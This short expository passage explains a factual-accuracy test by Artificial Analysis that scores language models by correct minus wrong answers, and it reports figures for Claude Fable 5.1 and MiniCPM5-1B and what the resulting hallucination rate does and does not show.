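Current language models come with no comparable guarantee. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and scores them by the percentage they answer correctly minus the percentage they answer wrongly. Declining to answer carries no penalty, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. At maximum effort, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43, so it answered about 24% wrongly. That is more than two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. The firm calls this share the hallucination rate, and the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. The test involves no online learning, and its results set no limit on how many mistakes a model will make elsewhere.
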